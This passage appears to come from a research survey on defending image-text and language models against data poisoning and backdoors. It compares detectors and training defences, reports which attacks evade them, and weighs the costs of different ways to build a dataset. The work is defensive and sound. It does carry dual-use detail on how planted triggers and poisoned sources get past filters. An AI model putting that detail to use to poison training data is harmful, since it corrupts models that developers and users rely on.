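Unlike quality filters, defences against poisoning are designed to find planted examples or to stop a model from learning what those examples have in common. Most of these defences rely on planted examples being unusual in some way. Rare genuine examples are also unusual, and discarding them might make a model less robust.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

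Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Suppose that 300 pictures of trains in a web scrape carry a photographer's watermark in one corner, and an attacker adds a small checkerboard to the same corner of 300 other train pictures. A model trained on the scrape may learn that either pattern means "train". Both patterns are small, appear equally often and come with correct captions. Someone who knows how photographers mark their work can call the watermark natural and the checkerboard suspicious, but that knowledge doesn't come from the dataset.

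Classical methods for handling corrupted data rely on knowing how the good data are distributed, for example that they follow a bell curve. No comparable description exists for photographs. To illustrate the problem, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the answer of a model trained on these data towards "cat". They also point out that pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". That answer isn't clearly wrong, since the picture now contains a tennis ball.

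Every defence therefore needs an assumption, which may not hold. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Planted and clean examples form separate groups in a model's internal vectors | The attacker designs examples that mix with the clean ones |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
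| Planted examples don't help the model on clean data | The attacker uses correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

Defences that make the last assumption can guarantee that no attack below a certain size succeeds. One such defence splits the training set into, say, 250 parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Five planted pictures can then influence at most five votes. But five genuine pictures of a rare animal also reach at most five models, and the other 245 can outvote them. Khaddaj and colleagues report that an existing defence of this kind stays competitive in accuracy only if it guards against a limited number of planted examples.

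They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Write *g*(*k*) for a model's average performance on examples with a feature when the training set contains exactly *k* other examples with it. The feature's strength is the improvement from one more example:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

They trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a small labelled image dataset, to measure this for a small red square on 1% of the pictures. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation, and it removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. It worked against a range of standard attacks on ordinary classifiers.

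The assumption fails when a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because a single extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. If the trigger is weaker, the algorithm could remove the dog pictures and leave the backdoor. They argue that the stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to prefer removing the weaker one. This makes sense for a defender who only wants to prevent manipulation, but not for one who also needs the model to recognise the dogs.

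### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural backdoors are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models from public websites for fixed changes that make a model misclassify most inputs but leave the originals recognisable to a person. They found 315 such backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

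A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made one ImageNet model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the result for 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the datasets, and to a lesser extent to model design and training methods. Retraining the models to resist such changes removed the backdoors and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

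An attacker who plants a trigger already knows it, but has to search a trained model to find a natural backdoor. Defenders have trouble telling the two kinds of backdoor apart. Finding a working trigger with a scanner doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, and removing every planted example wouldn't guarantee a model without backdoors.

### Finding planted pairs by their neighbours

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, assume that planted and clean examples have different positions in a model's internal vector space. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, including the planted examples. They then compare each image's vector with the image and text vectors in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, and measure the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour.

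At a poison rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains only 0.2 planted pairs on average, so almost all neighbours of a planted image are clean. Training has moved the patched images away from ordinary ones, which makes these neighbours distant. To allow for regions where all vectors are far apart, one version of the method compares an image's distance with those of its neighbours:

score(*q*) = (1/*k*) · Σ_*o* [ *d*(*q*) / *d*(*o*) ]

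Here *d* is the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, and the sum covers the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of image *q*. In an invented example, a planted image with a distance of 0.9 whose neighbours have distances of 0.3 scores 3, while an ordinary image scores about 1. A refinement called DAO also accounts for the number of dimensions in which the data spread around each neighbour.

Huang and colleagues tested the DAO score on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download. With a ResNet-50 image encoder and a patch on 0.01% of the images, a planted pair scored higher than a clean one 99.9% of the time. Even so, a cut-off that caught 95% of the planted pairs also flagged 0.28% of the clean ones. It flagged about 6,400 clean pairs and 220 planted ones, or roughly 29 clean pairs for every planted one.

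To be safe, they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. Before filtering, nine attacks succeeded between 67% and 100% of the time. Afterwards, seven of them succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. A colour filter used as a trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers aimed at different classes worked 15% of the time.

Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer as the image encoder. For patched pictures with correct captions, the planted pair had the higher score only 71% of the time, though the attack also rarely worked on that model. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other model on it. In another test, an attacker who knew the detection method tried to make planted images less conspicuous by adjusting the training, and failed. But someone who only publishes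 poisoned pages can't adjust the training, and this test doesn't show whether they could choose less conspicuous examples instead.

When they applied the method to Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, some of the highest-scoring pictures were placeholders for images that were no longer available. The dataset also contained 798 similar pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They optimised a trigger starting from one of these pictures, and it made their own CLIP model give the cake caption for 92% of ImageNet test images. The same procedure produced a trigger with 99% success on a public model trained on Conceptual 12M.

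Huang and colleagues conclude that the cakes created an unintentional backdoor. As a check, they ran the procedure twice for great white sharks and reached only 45% and 13%. However, those runs started from random pixels instead of a real picture, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changing which captions a model learns from

Other defences keep the suspect pairs but change how a model trains on them. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which breaks the link between a planted image and its caption. It keeps a changing pool of random captions, equal to 2% of the dataset. On every third pass over the data, it pairs each image with the closest caption in the pool instead of its original caption. A photograph of a deer with planted captions about trucks will then usually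 get a caption from another category. RoCLIP also randomly crops and recolours images and replaces or deletes words in captions.

The same researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, later developed SafeCLIP, a method that separates trusted from suspect image-caption pairs (*Better Safe than Sorry*, 2023). SafeCLIP first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone for five passes. This groups similar images together and similar captions together without linking a planted image to its false caption. One pass with the normal CLIP loss and a very low learning rate then loosely connects the large groups of images and captions.

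At that point, genuine pairs tend to have higher similarity than planted ones. SafeCLIP fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities and treats a pair as safe if it has a more than 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher mean. The model learns image-caption links only from safe pairs, but it still learns from the images and captions of the other pairs separately. After each pass, the safe set grows by 1% of the dataset.

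*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) repairs an already poisoned CLIP model by training it further on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. It combines the usual CLIP loss with a second loss that gives similar vectors to altered copies of the same image or the same caption. Both losses were necessary, because a patch still worked 99.8% of the time when the model was trained with the CLIP loss alone. Using only the second loss reduced the patch's success rate to 0.9% but also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 19.1% to 13.1%.

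The table gives the developers' own results for all four defences. ImageNet accuracy is zero-shot, and the poison rates for RoCLIP are calculated from the number of planted pairs.

| Defence and training data | Attack | Poison rate | Attack success before and after | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour filter, 2.3 million pairs | Patch | 0.01% | 100%, 0% | 17.0%, 16.2% |
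| RoCLIP, 1 million pairs | 16 chosen photographs | 0.08% | 93.8%, 12.5% | 9.6%, 6.6% |
| RoCLIP, 1 million pairs | Patch | 0.015% | 78%, 0% | 9.6%, 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP, 3 million pairs | 16 chosen photographs | 0.05% | 93.8%, 0% | 19.4%, 18.2% |
| SafeCLIP, 3 million pairs | Patch | 0.05% | 100%, 0% | 19.4%, 18.2% |
| CleanCLIP, 3 million pairs | Patch | 0.05% | 99.9%, 10.5% | 19.1%, 18.1% |

Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP model by training it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs, which reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and ImageNet accuracy from 58.4% to 57.0%. This test is closer to real use than one on a model trained on 3 million pairs, but they added the poison during a short final stage, not during the original training.

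CleanCLIP depends on having clean pairs. Bansal and colleagues took theirs from Conceptual Captions and assumed that their copy was clean before they added poison. Huang and colleagues later found the birthday cakes in this dataset. At the rate they reported, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about 30 of these cakes, so CleanCLIP might leave an unintentional backdoor of this kind in place.

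### Attacks that get past the defences

Huang and colleagues tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against the same attacks they had used to test their own method. The table shows how often five of those attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Neighbour filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
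| Colour filter over the whole picture | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint second picture over the first | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| One chosen photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both stopped the standard patch but failed against some other attacks. The last row concerns a single photograph, so each figure in it is one success or failure. The fourth row conflicts with SafeCLIP's original results, in which a similar attack on the same dataset succeeded only 0.3% of the time. The two teams used different attack settings, and Huang and colleagues were comparing competing methods with their own, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

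Any defence that relies on mismatches between pictures and captions has trouble when the planted captions are correct. Bansal and colleagues tried an older method, which identifies planted examples by how quickly a model learns them. It found 65% of 1,500 patched pictures with false captions, but only 3 of 1,500 with correct ones.

### Whether the defences also discount useful rare pairs

The main evaluations of these four defences don't measure out-of-distribution robustness. Huang and colleagues used seven ordinary image tests, including ImageNet and tests on small everyday objects and traffic signs. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP were tested on ten ordinary datasets, and CleanCLIP on ImageNet's validation images. None of these evaluations includes ImageNet's companion sets, so they don't show whether a defence changes effective robustness.

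After Huang and colleagues removed 10% of the pairs, ImageNet accuracy, measured by fitting a linear classifier to the image vectors, fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points in all eight comparisons. Zero-shot accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and they say that the filtering did not affect performance. At the poison rates they used, at least 99% of the removed pairs were not planted. Some of these were useless placeholders, but others may have been valuable. Removing 10% at random might have lowered accuracy by as much, but they don't report that comparison.

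The neighbour method probably spares most of the material that makes CLIP robust. An image can have 16 neighbours of its own kind in a batch of 2,048 if that kind makes up about 0.8% of the dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that at least 7.9% of their LAION images were renditions, which would put about 160 in each batch, so sketches and paintings should not stand out as a group. Images of rarer kinds have to resemble other images to avoid a high score. A picture of an unusual beetle may be close enough to pictures of other insects, but an unusual medical scan may have no close neighbours.

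RoCLIP handles rare subjects less well. If ten captions in a million name a particular beetle, a random pool of 20,000 captions has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. A photograph of the beetle then gets a less accurate caption, for the same reason that a planted image loses its planted caption. Training still uses the photograph's original caption on two of every three passes.

Yang and colleagues tested altered images and captions with and without re-matching, using 100,000 pairs. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 reached 62.1% with ordinary CLIP training, 72.9% with the alterations alone and 67.1% with RoCLIP, which uses both. Re-matching lowered accuracy by almost 6 points, but comparisons between RoCLIP and ordinary CLIP don't show this loss because the alterations more than made up for it. The alterations alone stopped most of the targeted attacks, and adding re-matching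 stopped the rest.

SafeCLIP's safe set started at 11.4% of a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and reached 80% after 64 passes. The pairs added last, or never, are those whose images and captions the model matches least well. Rare subjects seem likely to be among them, since the first training steps mainly connect large groups. However, SafeCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on the ten tests was 0.9 points higher than ordinary CLIP's. Yang and colleagues did not report separate results for rare subjects.

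CleanCLIP doesn't discard pairs from the original training set, but the model may forget part of what it learned from them. When the clean pairs came from a different dataset, average ImageNet accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%. Bansal and colleagues also tried further training on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, which reduced most backdoors' success rates to zero and raised ImageNet accuracy to about 41%. That gain isn't evidence that the model became more robust, because fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels removed most of the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Training the whole image encoder on such labels could have a similar effect.

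### A trade-off in a simpler setting

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, claims that no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing some of a model's ability to fit data. The theory concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training examples and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. Suppose an attacker plants *m* nearly identical examples with the same false label in a training set of *n* examples. With a common measure of similarity, and a label of 1, their effect on an input with the trigger is

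effect = *a* · *m* / (*n* · *λ* + *m*)

where *a* is the similarity of that input to the planted examples, from 0 to 1, and *λ* controls how strongly the method smooths its predictions.

One way to look for poison is to measure how sharply a prediction changes when the input changes slightly. In Granziol's model, the signal that the planted examples produce is

signal = (*r*² / *ℓ*⁴) · effect²

Here *r* is the distance between the input and the planted examples, and *ℓ* is the distance over which similarity fades. With *ℓ* = 1, *r* = 0.1 and an effect of 0.9, the signal is only 0.008. An attack can therefore be almost fully effective and nearly undetectable by this kind of test.

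Granziol analyses a defence that penalises a model during training if small changes in its inputs change its loss. For kernel regression, he proves that a stronger penalty always reduces the model's capacity to fit data and increases its error on the training set. The proof doesn't cover other defences, such as removing planted examples before training.

Experiments with a deep network on small labelled images show the trade-off. In the results below, 2% of the training images carried a trigger.

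| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 training passes, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by several points. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points, but it also made the attack succeed more often. The resulting model had 79.1% accuracy and 70.7% attack success, almost the same as the 79.2% and 72.0% of a model trained for less time with a weaker penalty. These figures don't support Granziol's conclusion that longer training with the penalty can make models both highly accurate and robust to poisoning.

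The study doesn't show that the trade-off holds for web-scale training. Its experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR datasets, with no captions or contrastive loss. A poison rate of 2% is 200 times the 0.01% that was enough for a backdoor in CLIP. The formula also implies that, if *λ* stays fixed, the number of planted examples needed for a given effect grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The language-model experiments found a nearly constant number instead, which would fit the formula only if *n* · *λ* stayed about the same. The accuracy figures come from the usual test images, so they don't show how the penalty affects accuracy under distribution shift.

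### Planted text

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP depend on comparing an image with its caption, but web text has no paired caption. Developers of language models can still look for suspicious documents, but Khaddaj and colleagues' argument also applies to text. A search for rare strings that recur across documents might find an artificial trigger, but it would probably miss an ordinary file path used as a trigger, because file paths also occur in clean documents. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of trigger was far more effective than a rare string.

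Planted opinions are even harder to detect. A hundred comments favoring Boeing over Airbus may come from one attacker or from a hundred people, and the wording could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would need information from outside the text, such as when the comments appeared and which accounts posted them, but training corpora usually no longer include this information.

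## Comparing ways to build a dataset by cost, robustness and attack surface

A builder who wants to know when a comment was posted, or by which account, has to save that information while collecting the data. Choices at this stage also affect the dataset's cost and what a model can learn from it. Builders can pay people to label every item, take a few selected sources, use only openly licensed material, or filter a crawl of the whole web. They can also check where each item came from, have a language model rewrite the text, or use a small trusted set to clean a large crawl.

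### The price of looking at everything

CLIP's training set has 400 million image-text pairs. Suppose a reviewer earns $15 an hour and needs five seconds to decide whether a picture and its caption belong together. Reviewing the whole set then takes

400,000,000 × 5 seconds = 2 billion seconds, or about 556,000 hours

and costs about $8.3 million, or two cents per pair. DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion pairs is 32 times as large, so reviewing it would take almost 18 million hours and cost about $267 million.

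Carlini and Terzis ruled out full manual review because it would remove the reason for using uncurated data. They had given two reasons for using it, low cost and robustness. Review would remove the cost advantage, but the evidence on CLIP suggests that most of the robustness would remain if reviewers rejected only false or malicious pairs. The $8.3 million cost of review at CLIP's scale is also not far from the several million dollars that ImageNet's labels cost. The objection is much stronger for DataComp's pool.

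Two cents per pair may be too low. If ImageNet's labels cost $3 million and covered all 14.2 million images in its older, larger release, each image cost about 21 cents. At that price, reviewing CLIP's training set would cost about $85 million. Reviewers would also miss some planted pairs. If they caught 95% of 300, the remaining 15 would probably be too few for a backdoor, but three planted pairs were sometimes enough to change how a model classified one photograph. A reviewer might also see nothing wrong with a correctly captioned picture that has a small patch in the corner.

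Text takes much longer to review. The web pages in Olmo 3's training mix contain about 4.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.4 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 225 million hours and cost $3.4 billion at the same wage. Both figures would be somewhat lower if reviewers read repeated documents only once.

Human review becomes affordable if software selects the pairs to check. The neighbour-based detector by Huang and colleagues flagged 0.28% of clean pairs at a cut-off that caught 95% of the planted ones. If the same rate held for CLIP's training set, reviewers would have to check about 1.1 million pairs, taking 1,600 hours and costing about $23,000. They could keep unusual but clean pairs that the detector alone would discard, such as a photograph of a rare beetle with its caption. But Huang and colleagues tested their detector on a far smaller dataset and without human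 review, so nobody knows how well this combination would work.

### Openly licensed text from 30 sources

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte text corpus from 30 sources. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include research papers, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, source code, wikis and books published before 1929.

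The builders wanted to avoid the legal and ethical problems of training on unlicensed text, not to prevent poisoning. They still had to decide which sources to trust, because websites often republish other people's work under a false open licence. They left out several existing collections with unreliable licence information. For speech, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, which gave them 1.1 million videos to transcribe. For web text, they used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with an open Creative Commons licence. They then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those that licensed all their content this way.

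Checking a channel or domain once takes far less work than checking every video or page. The YouTube channels that the builders accepted supplied an average of about 550 videos each. But this check establishes only who owns the content, not whether an outsider has added something harmful to it.

To compare the Common Pile with other corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but significantly worse than the FineWeb model on three tests of everyday reasoning. They cite work showing that results on one of these three depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. As with CLIP and sketches, a model does worse on material that its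 training sources leave out.

Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens from the Common Pile, beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests. Openly licensed text can therefore produce useful models. However, these tests measure general performance, not how much accuracy a model keeps under distribution shift.

### Whether selected sources are safer

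A corpus built from 30 sources has fewer entry points than a crawl of the whole web, but an attacker can identify them in advance. An attacker who plants comments across the web would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus like Dolma 3. If the list of sources is published, the attacker can target only the ones that accept contributions.

The number of sources therefore matters less than who can write to them. Nobody can add text to a book printed in 1910, and few people can add to a parliamentary record. But the Common Pile also includes wikis, StackExchange's question-and-answer sites, public chat logs and discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can start a project and give it an open licence. Moderators protect some of these sources, and filters remove some of what they miss, but the comparisons by Kandpal and colleagues don't measure how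 much planted text would survive.

Repetition can make a small source more attractive to attackers. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their better and smaller sources up to six times when training on 1 trillion tokens, and up to 16 times when training on 2 trillion. For planted text to appear 250 times in training, an attacker would need about 42 documents in a source repeated six times, or 16 in a source repeated 16 times. An attacker would probably need more than this in practice, because repeated copies may affect a model less than different documents do.

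Keeping a pipeline secret makes attacks harder to prepare, but it also makes successful ones harder for outsiders to find. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can study the sources and filters of open projects such as Olmo and FineWeb and adapt their text before posting it. The paper leaves open how much this would help. But researchers needed published datasets to find lapsed domains in LAION and the page from a crawler trap in FineWeb.

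Selected sources are probably safer if outsiders can't write to them. Using only such sources would exclude much of the informal and recent writing on the web, and the poor results on everyday reasoning suggest that this hurts performance.

### Hashes and the harmless files they reject

A builder can also keep a wide range of content and check that it hasn't changed. To prevent split-view poisoning, in which someone replaces an image after the builder has listed its address, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. The user's software then discards any downloaded image whose hash doesn't match the published one. This check can't detect images that were already poisoned when the builder collected them.

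LAION and Conceptual Captions now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the requests to their test domains. But users may not turn the option on. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already included hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

The cost in lost images can be high. Carlini and colleagues compared a copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 with what they downloaded from the same addresses in 2023:

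| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Identical to the original file | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

A hash check would therefore reject 62% of the images that were still available. Most of these were probably harmless, because a website changes an image's hash just by resizing or re-encoding it. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more images. But they offer little protection, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

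The hash check keeps more images from websites that never alter their files, and nobody has measured whether these sites cover fewer subjects or styles. Its effect may therefore differ from that of removing images at random, which would lower a model's accuracy but probably not its effective robustness, since random subsets of a dataset give about the same effective robustness as the whole.

People could check the changed images instead of discarding them. At five seconds per image, checking the 1.8 million changed images in Conceptual Captions would take 2,500 hours and cost $37,500. Checking the 183 million in LAION-400M would cost about $3.8 million.

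### Random and delayed snapshots

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues propose that the snapshot program copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit to fall just before the copy. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so the program would have about a 10% chance (2.5 / 24) of copying a vandalized article before they revert the edit.

The other option is to make a first copy, wait a day, and then apply the corrections trusted moderators have made since. Moderators catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would reduce the surviving share from half to a tenth. The main drawback is a later release.

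Both figures come from past edits, not from a trial. The 10% of articles left exposed by random order is higher than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could poison under the current system, but the 6.5% rests on much more cautious assumptions about the attacker's chances. The difference therefore doesn't mean that random order would make matters worse, and the two figures can't be used to calculate its benefit. Attackers could also target articles that few people watch, use several accounts to restore their edits, or make changes too subtle for moderators to notice.

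### Comments, page history and agreement between websites

Ordinary web pages have no trusted original to compare against and often no moderator. Graf and colleagues suggest three controls for these pages but didn't test any.

The first is comment-aware extraction, in which software removes a page's comments or filters them separately from the main text. Removing all comments would block planted ones but also discard honest discussion. Kandpal and colleagues included online forums partly because they help models learn the structure of conversations. Filtering comments separately would keep more of the honest discussion, but the filter would have to detect planted comments.

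The second control uses provenance, or information about where a text came from, to flag or give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. If 3.4% of crawled pages have comments and about 23% of those accept them without an account, the control would affect about 0.8% of the crawl. Little content would be lost, but attackers could respond by creating accounts.

The third is to compare successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. But most new comments are presumably honest, and a page crawled for the first time has no earlier version to compare. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that changes to a page show whether it can be trusted, because ordinary pages can change by any amount. Looking only at changes in the comment section would reduce this problem but not solve it.

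Website owners could make it harder to poison training data through comments by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and moderating what they write. WordPress runs a large share of the pages with comments, so changes to it could protect many sites at once. Owners would bear the cost, though they would also get less spam.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. This would force an attacker to control more sites, but it would favour widely copied pictures such as stock photographs and exclude unusual photographs that appear only on their owners' sites. The websites also have to be independent of each other. The Pravda network, for example, published on 150 sites in 2024, so agreement among them would be little evidence that a pair is trustworthy.

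### Rewriting and small trusted sets

Machine rewriting removes gibberish triggers far better than it removes planted claims, and it requires running a language model on every document. It could make the corpus less varied, particularly if the model rewrites everything in the style of Wikipedia. None of the experiments described here measures how this affects robustness.

Rewriting can also conflict with the aim of using only openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because it is not yet clear whether anyone can release such text under an open licence. Rewriting their corpus would therefore require a model trained only on openly licensed text.

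A small trusted set costs much less to check than the full crawl. At about two cents per pair, reviewing the 100,000 pairs used for CleanCLIP would cost about $2,100, and reviewing the 30 million used for a public Data Filtering Network about $625,000. CleanCLIP did not test its repaired models under distribution shift. Models trained on data from Data Filtering Networks did slightly worse on shifted test sets than their ImageNet accuracy would predict.

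Reviewers who look at one image-caption pair at a time could still miss a pattern across pairs. The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions had accurate captions, and only their repetition was suspicious. Showing reviewers similar pairs together would make such groups easier to notice.

### What governments advise

The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance adopts most of Carlini and colleagues' recommendations. The agencies ask dataset builders to publish hashes, periodically re-download their listed files, and remove or review any that have changed. They ask users to discard files that fail the hash check and to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

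For web crawls, the agencies recommend relying on agreement between many websites. They advise organisations that can't check for malicious or inaccurate material to avoid web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. This could exclude many smaller organisations from using such data. The agencies also consider it impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods, because filtering at this scale is still a subject of research. Organisations therefore have no clear standard for deciding whether their checks are sufficient.

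In experiments on both CLIP and language models, extra clean data did little against a backdoor once there were a few hundred planted examples. This fits poorly with the agencies' suggestion to add clean data so that it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" it.

The agencies also want model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier could truthfully certify this after barely checking its data. It would be more useful for suppliers to show how they searched and how well their search finds deliberately planted examples. The agencies do ask for test results on filtering where possible.

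The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) is more cautious about what defences can achieve. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It recommends limiting access to training data, cleaning and validating it, and recording its origin and integrity. It also warns that cleaning works poorly against stealthy attacks and better when an attacker controls a relatively large share of the data.

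NIST also lists differential privacy as a possible defence. It limits how much any single training example can affect the model, which should weaken a small group of planted examples. But it also limits the effect of rare genuine examples, and NIST notes that models trained this way may be less accurate. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act calls for measures against data poisoning in high-risk AI systems, where appropriate, but doesn't prescribe a particular control.

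### What AI developers disclose

Open projects such as Olmo 3 and the Common Pile publish their data and processing steps, so outsiders can look for planted text. Developers of commercial models usually describe their data in much less detail. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 description of the training data for its Claude 4 models, quoted by the software developer Willison, lists public web pages, data from other companies and paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and data generated by Anthropic. Anthropic also said that website owners could easily identify its crawler. Outsiders can use such a list to identify possible entry points for planted text, but not to judge how well the developer guards them.

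There is little evidence on disclosures in 2026. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about "contaminated training data" in the two models' documentation. AI researchers often use that term for training data that includes leaked test questions, so the criticism may not be about poisoning. It doesn't show whether Anthropic has reduced its controls against poisoning, or what other developers disclose about theirs.

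### The options side by side

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment or count supports the entry, sometimes only on a small scale. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from a calculation or related evidence, and "unknown" means that the evidence discussed here doesn't settle the question.

| Option | Cost | Robustness | Attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled set | Several million dollars for ImageNet (inferred) | Low on the standard natural shifts (measured) | Narrow if people check every item and nobody can swap files later (inferred) |
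| A few selected web sources | Low if builders check sources, not items (inferred) | Varies by source, with none best on every shift (measured) | Fewer entry points, but known in advance (inferred) |
| Openly licensed text | Manual checks of sites and channels, at an unknown price (unknown) | Weak on some everyday reasoning, but not tested under shift (unknown) | Depends on how much comes from sources open to outsiders (inferred) |
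| Filtered crawl | Low per item (inferred) | High on the standard natural shifts (measured) | Wide, with about 0.13% of attempted comments reaching the corpus in a simulation (measured) |
| Crawl with hash checks | Loss of 62% of available images in one dataset after five years (measured) | Effect of the lost images not tested (unknown) | No later file swaps, but earlier poison remains (inferred) |
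| Crawl with comment and provenance controls | Loss of some honest comments and pages (unknown) | Not tested (unknown) | Narrower for planted comments (inferred) |
| Machine-rewritten text | A language model has to process every document (unknown) | Not tested (unknown) | Few gibberish triggers survive, but about two thirds of claims do (measured) |
| Small trusted set with a crawl | About $2,100 to review 100,000 pairs (inferred) | Slightly below expectation when the set trains a filter (inferred) | As wide as the crawl, but repair cut one backdoor's success to 10.5% (measured) |
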